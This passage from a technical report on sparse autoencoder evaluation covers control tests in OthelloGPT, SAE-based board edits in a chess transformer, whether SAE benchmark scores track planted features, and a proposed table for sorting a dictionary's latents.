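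The weights of all active latents add up to 1. If three attributes contribute equally in perpendicular directions, a latent for one attribute has a weight of 1/3, and a latent for the whole combination has a weight of 1. A good edit succeeds while removing little weight.

This measure would penalize combination latents in Othello too heavily. With 34 discs on the board, each contributing equally, replacing the latent for one disc removes about 3% of the weight. If the SAE instead has a latent for each arrangement of four discs, changing one disc removes about 12%. But the replacement latent restores the contributions of the other three discs, so the net change to the activation can be the same in both cases. It would be better to measure the net change as well.

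The control test also needs a catalogue, since Makelov and colleagues choose the attributes in advance. They call this a central limitation. An SAE could allow perfect control of all three attributes and still have thousands of meaningless latents.

The results also come from fairly favourable conditions. The TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents to match the three attributes, which researchers can't yet arrange for Othello. In another experiment, the researchers used TopK SAEs trained on a small story-writing model's full training data instead of sentences from the task, and replacing as many as eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised dictionary.

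A supervised dictionary could also be used on board games to test the catalogue itself. Researchers could fit one vector to each disc property, rebuild OthelloGPT's activations from those vectors, and put the result back into the model. If the model still predicted legal moves as well as before, the catalogue would contain most of what those predictions need. If it did much worse, either the catalogue would be missing something or the properties' contributions to the activations would not simply add together. The vectors would have to come from a regression on all the properties at once, rather than from simple averages, because neighbouring discs are correlated.

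### Editing a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested whether editing a chess model's representation of the board could control its moves. They trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of moves, then trained a gated SAE with 12,288 latents on each layer. For each test position, they found the piece the model was most likely to move and tried to delete it from the model's representation of the board. They then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without that piece.

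Edits along linear-probe directions gave an average of 88.8%, and SAE-based edits gave about 41%. Both figures are average shares of probability, not shares of edits that worked, although the paper's abstract calls them success rates.

Even with no edit, the model gives 41.0% of its probability to moves that remain legal, because it had already given some probability to moves by other pieces. Davis and colleagues say the SAE-based edits did only slightly better than this. If the same baseline applies to the probe edits, they closed about 81% of the gap between doing nothing and the model's normal 99.7%, while the SAE-based edits closed almost none of it. Random edits of the same size as the probe edits left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe edits changed it almost every time, so size alone does not explain the probes' effect.

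This is strong evidence against these particular SAE-based edits, but weaker evidence against individual latents. To make the edits, Davis and colleagues either trained a probe on all the latents and converted its weights back into a direction in the model, or took the average difference in latent activations between positions with and without a piece. Both methods blend many latents into one direction. Makelov and colleagues instead exchanged one or two active latents, which nobody tried here.

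Davis and colleagues think the SAEs failed because their training doesn't encourage latents to correspond to pieces and squares. Excessive sparsity may also have contributed. In a preprint of the same study, they report an average of only 14 active latents, too few to give each piece its own latent early in a chess game, when close to 32 pieces are on the board. The latents were also missing information. Probes trained on them identified the contents of at most 88% of squares, compared with 95% for probes trained on the model's own activations.

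### Which scores agree with planted features?

A score based on usefulness can also be misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin tested several scores that researchers use when they don't know the true features. He trained 35 SAEs on data with planted features, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and checked whether the SAEs whose directions best matched those features also scored best.

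He could test three of the scores this way. The first, sparse probing, limits a classifier to a few latents. The second, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a concept's latents affects other concepts. The third, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties and measures how much removing latents for the unwanted property corrects it.

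The table shows rank correlations with true quality. A value of 1 means the score puts the SAEs in exactly the right order, and a negative value means better SAEs tend to get lower scores.

| Score | Latents used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, logical combinations | 1, 4, 16 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
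| Spurious correlation removal | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Only sparse probing passes. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with ten latents, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin also tested features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. Targeted probe perturbation tracked overall quality better on those features than on features the SAEs should have learned, so it seems to measure something else.

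Sparse probing with 16 latents could hardly separate good SAEs from mediocre ones, because almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy. The method also uses only the most helpful latents, so it ignores unmatched latents much as coverage does.

It is also a weak test of the directions that the latents write back into the model. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a language model's SAE, the sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score for automatically written descriptions stayed at 0.790. But the RAVEL score, which tests whether researchers can edit one attribute without changing others, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Scores for reading and editing therefore catch different faults. Chanin could not check RAVEL or the automatic descriptions against planted features because both need real language.

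### Hiding part of a complete catalogue

These checks use the full list of planted features, so they don't show how much a score changes when the list is incomplete. Researchers could measure that by hiding part of the list:

1. Train several SAEs on data with planted features and compute their true scores from the full list.
2. Hide some of the features and score the same SAEs against the rest.
3. Record the error in each score and whether the SAEs are still in the right order.
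4. Repeat with different features hidden.

Yang and colleagues did something similar for knowledge graphs when they removed facts from their artificial family tree. This report only proposes doing so for SAEs, but measured precision would depend heavily on which features are hidden. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 live latents, of which 3,000 each detect a different planted feature and the others are errors, so its true precision is 73%. If a random quarter of the 16,384 features stays on the list, about 750 latents will match, and measured precision will be 18%. If the most common quarter stays, and 2,700 of the 3,000 latents detect those features, measured precision will be 66%.

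Hiding features at random produces the larger error in this example but would probably not change the ranking, as with SAEs A and B. Keeping only common features could be worse for rankings because it favours SAEs that miss rare ones. The most realistic test would imitate a human catalogue, for example by keeping general features and hiding their more specific children. It would also reveal false labels, since a precision rule would give the parent's label to a latent that represents a hidden child.

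Hiding features can also change, unnoticed, how a score treats useless latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair latents with planted features one to one and average the similarity of the pairs. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, every latent has a partner, so a useless latent lowers the average. If only 1,638 features remain on the list, 2,458 latents have no partner and are left out of the average, including most of the useless ones.

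Board games provide no true score to compare with, but researchers could still split the catalogue of known features and rank SAEs once by how well they detect discs and again by how well they detect flips and recent moves. If the two rankings disagreed, researchers could not rely on either one for features that nobody has listed. Agreement would be less informative, because people chose both parts of the catalogue.

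### A reporting table for one dictionary

Instead of combining everything in one number, researchers could report how many latents fall into each group. Zhang's counts for the layer 0 transcoder, with a match defined as an F1 above 0.90, fill in most of such a table:

| Group | How to decide | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | One catalogue entry fits the latent | 219, including combinations |
| Combination | Only two or more entries together fit it | Included above |
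| Unmatched but needed | Nothing fits, but the latent is in the set that keeps predictions accurate | 72 |
| Unmatched and unneeded | Nothing fits, and the predictions stay accurate without the latent | 252 |
| Dead | The latent never fires on the test games | 7,649 |

Reporting the number of tests in each decision tree would distinguish single properties from combinations. A separate row for untested latents would also help, because 285 of the 324 unmatched latents here fired too rarely for Zhang to fit a tree. The matched rows need the random-weights control suggested earlier.

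The table shows how much the score depends on the policy for unmatched latents. Of the 543 live latents, 40% match a known feature. Counting the needed but unmatched latents as real features too would raise the score to 54%, and counting every live latent would raise it to 100%.

An "unneeded" latent is not necessarily an error, especially if it rarely fires. Removing a latent that fires on 0.1% of positions can lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if every prediction on those positions becomes wrong. A latent for a rare move such as en passant could easily look unneeded for this reason. Researchers should therefore measure the effect of removing a latent only on positions where it fires.
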